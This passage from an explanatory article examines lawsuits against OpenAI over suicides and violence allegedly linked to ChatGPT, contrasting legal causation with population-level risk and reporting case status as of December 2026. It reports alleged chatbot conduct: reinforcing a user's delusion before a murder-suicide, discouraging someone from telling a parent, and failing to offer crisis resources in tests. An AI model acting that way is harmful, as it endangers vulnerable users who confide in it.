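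Some of them would have discussed suicide with ChatGPT shortly before, because so many people use it and some confide in it. OpenAI faces dozens of private lawsuits over suicides, mental health crises and violence, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). That is far fewer than 9,500, but the gap is weak evidence about risk in either direction, because lawyers bring only cases they hope to win and many families never read the chats.

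A serious effect could also be invisible in national statistics. If ChatGPT caused 1% of those 9,500 deaths, that would be 95 a year. The United States has about 49,000 suicides a year, and the total can change by more than 95 from one year to the next for other reasons.

### A cause of one death and a raised risk across users

Families in these cases have to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. A jury would not have to decide whether chatbots raise the suicide rate. Under California's standard jury instructions, conduct causes harm if it was a substantial factor, meaning one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. Conduct generally does not qualify if the same harm would have happened without it.

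Researchers who study risk ask whether more users die than would have died without the chatbot. The two questions can have different answers. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two chatbots each have a million users, and 140 people in each group would die by suicide in a year if the chatbot did not exist.

| | Deaths prevented | Deaths caused | Total deaths | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
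| Chatbot A | 30 | 10 | 120 | −14% |
| Chatbot B | 0 | 20 | 160 | +14% |

A chatbot could lower the suicide rate among its users and still cause ten deaths. Each of the ten families could then truthfully claim that their relative would have lived without it. A study of all the chatbot's users would show a benefit, but that would not refute any family's claim.

Chatbot B raises the suicide rate, but it caused only 20 of the 160 deaths. If a family's only evidence were the raised risk, the probability that the chatbot caused their relative's death would be 12.5%, far below "more likely than not". For a chatbot that prevents no deaths, statistics alone would meet that standard only if use more than doubled the risk, to over 280 deaths.

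Evidence about the individual can change the odds considerably. A transcript in which a chatbot talks someone out of telling a parent makes it more likely that the death was one of the 20. A long record of suicide attempts before the person used a chatbot makes it less likely, although such a person may also be more easily influenced.

In its answer to the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI uses "cause" in the legal sense. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company as arguing that, to the extent "any 'cause' can be attributed" to the death, it was Adam's own misuse. This argument concerns one person's conduct, so accepting or rejecting it would not show how several hours of chatbot use a day affects other users.

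Courts can treat two deaths separately even when both are linked to the same chatbot conversations. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his belief that she was spying on him. Their estates sued in different courts, and OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss or pause the case over his death. Legal Newsline reports that the judge refused in April 2026, partly because the question of whether ChatGPT caused her death was not necessarily the same as whether it caused his.

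Shamblin's parents accuse OpenAI of manslaughter and of deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide, according to the Volokh Conspiracy. Those claims depend mainly on what ChatGPT wrote and what OpenAI knew. Hours of use can support a claim that ChatGPT's design fostered dependence, but a jury could reach a verdict for either side without deciding whether long use is dangerous.

### Where the lawsuits stand in December 2026

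The Raine and Shamblin cases are now part of a coordinated proceeding in California, in which one judge manages related lawsuits. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court approved the arrangement for 12 cases, including Brooks's, and paused them until a judge took over. OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam's father opposed it. In its order, the court did not address whether any of the claims were true.

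In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that Habib's parents filed their case on 14 October and that their lawyers expect it to join the others. As of early December, no trial date or ruling on causation was known in the coordinated cases. The settlement ended Setzer's case.

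The proceeding could produce better evidence than the complaints contain. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect to examine terabytes of electronic records. Full transcripts would show what Adam and the others wrote before and after their use rose, and medical records could show when their treatment changed. But these records, like the chat logs of people who became delusional, would probably not include comparable users who came to no harm.

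State governments have also sued. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'People are getting hurt'* (2026). Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits on 14 October, and Oregon sued on 17 November. Texas has also sued, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*.

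In the eight October lawsuits, states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it was not, according to Bernard and Hendrix. A state can generally prove that a company misled consumers without proving that its product caused a particular death. The states also accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance by exposing residents to health risks. That claim relates more closely to whether chatbot use raises the risk of harm, because it concerns the whole population.

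In response to the Texas lawsuit, OpenAI said it had worked with experts to improve ChatGPT and add safeguards, and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. As of early December, no court was known to have ruled on the merits of any of the state cases. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) note in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that each of the eight states sued in its own courts, so judges could reach different conclusions about the same conduct.

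Oregon's lawsuit cites an assessment of the teen version of ChatGPT by Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families. In tests with more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, the chatbot offered no hotline, professional or other medical resource 25% of the time. The number of teenagers harmed by such failures is unknown.

Oregon is seeking at least $2.035 billion. According to Freedom Bunker, the state based that figure on how many children in Oregon use ChatGPT or have access to it, so even a full award would not show how many had been harmed.
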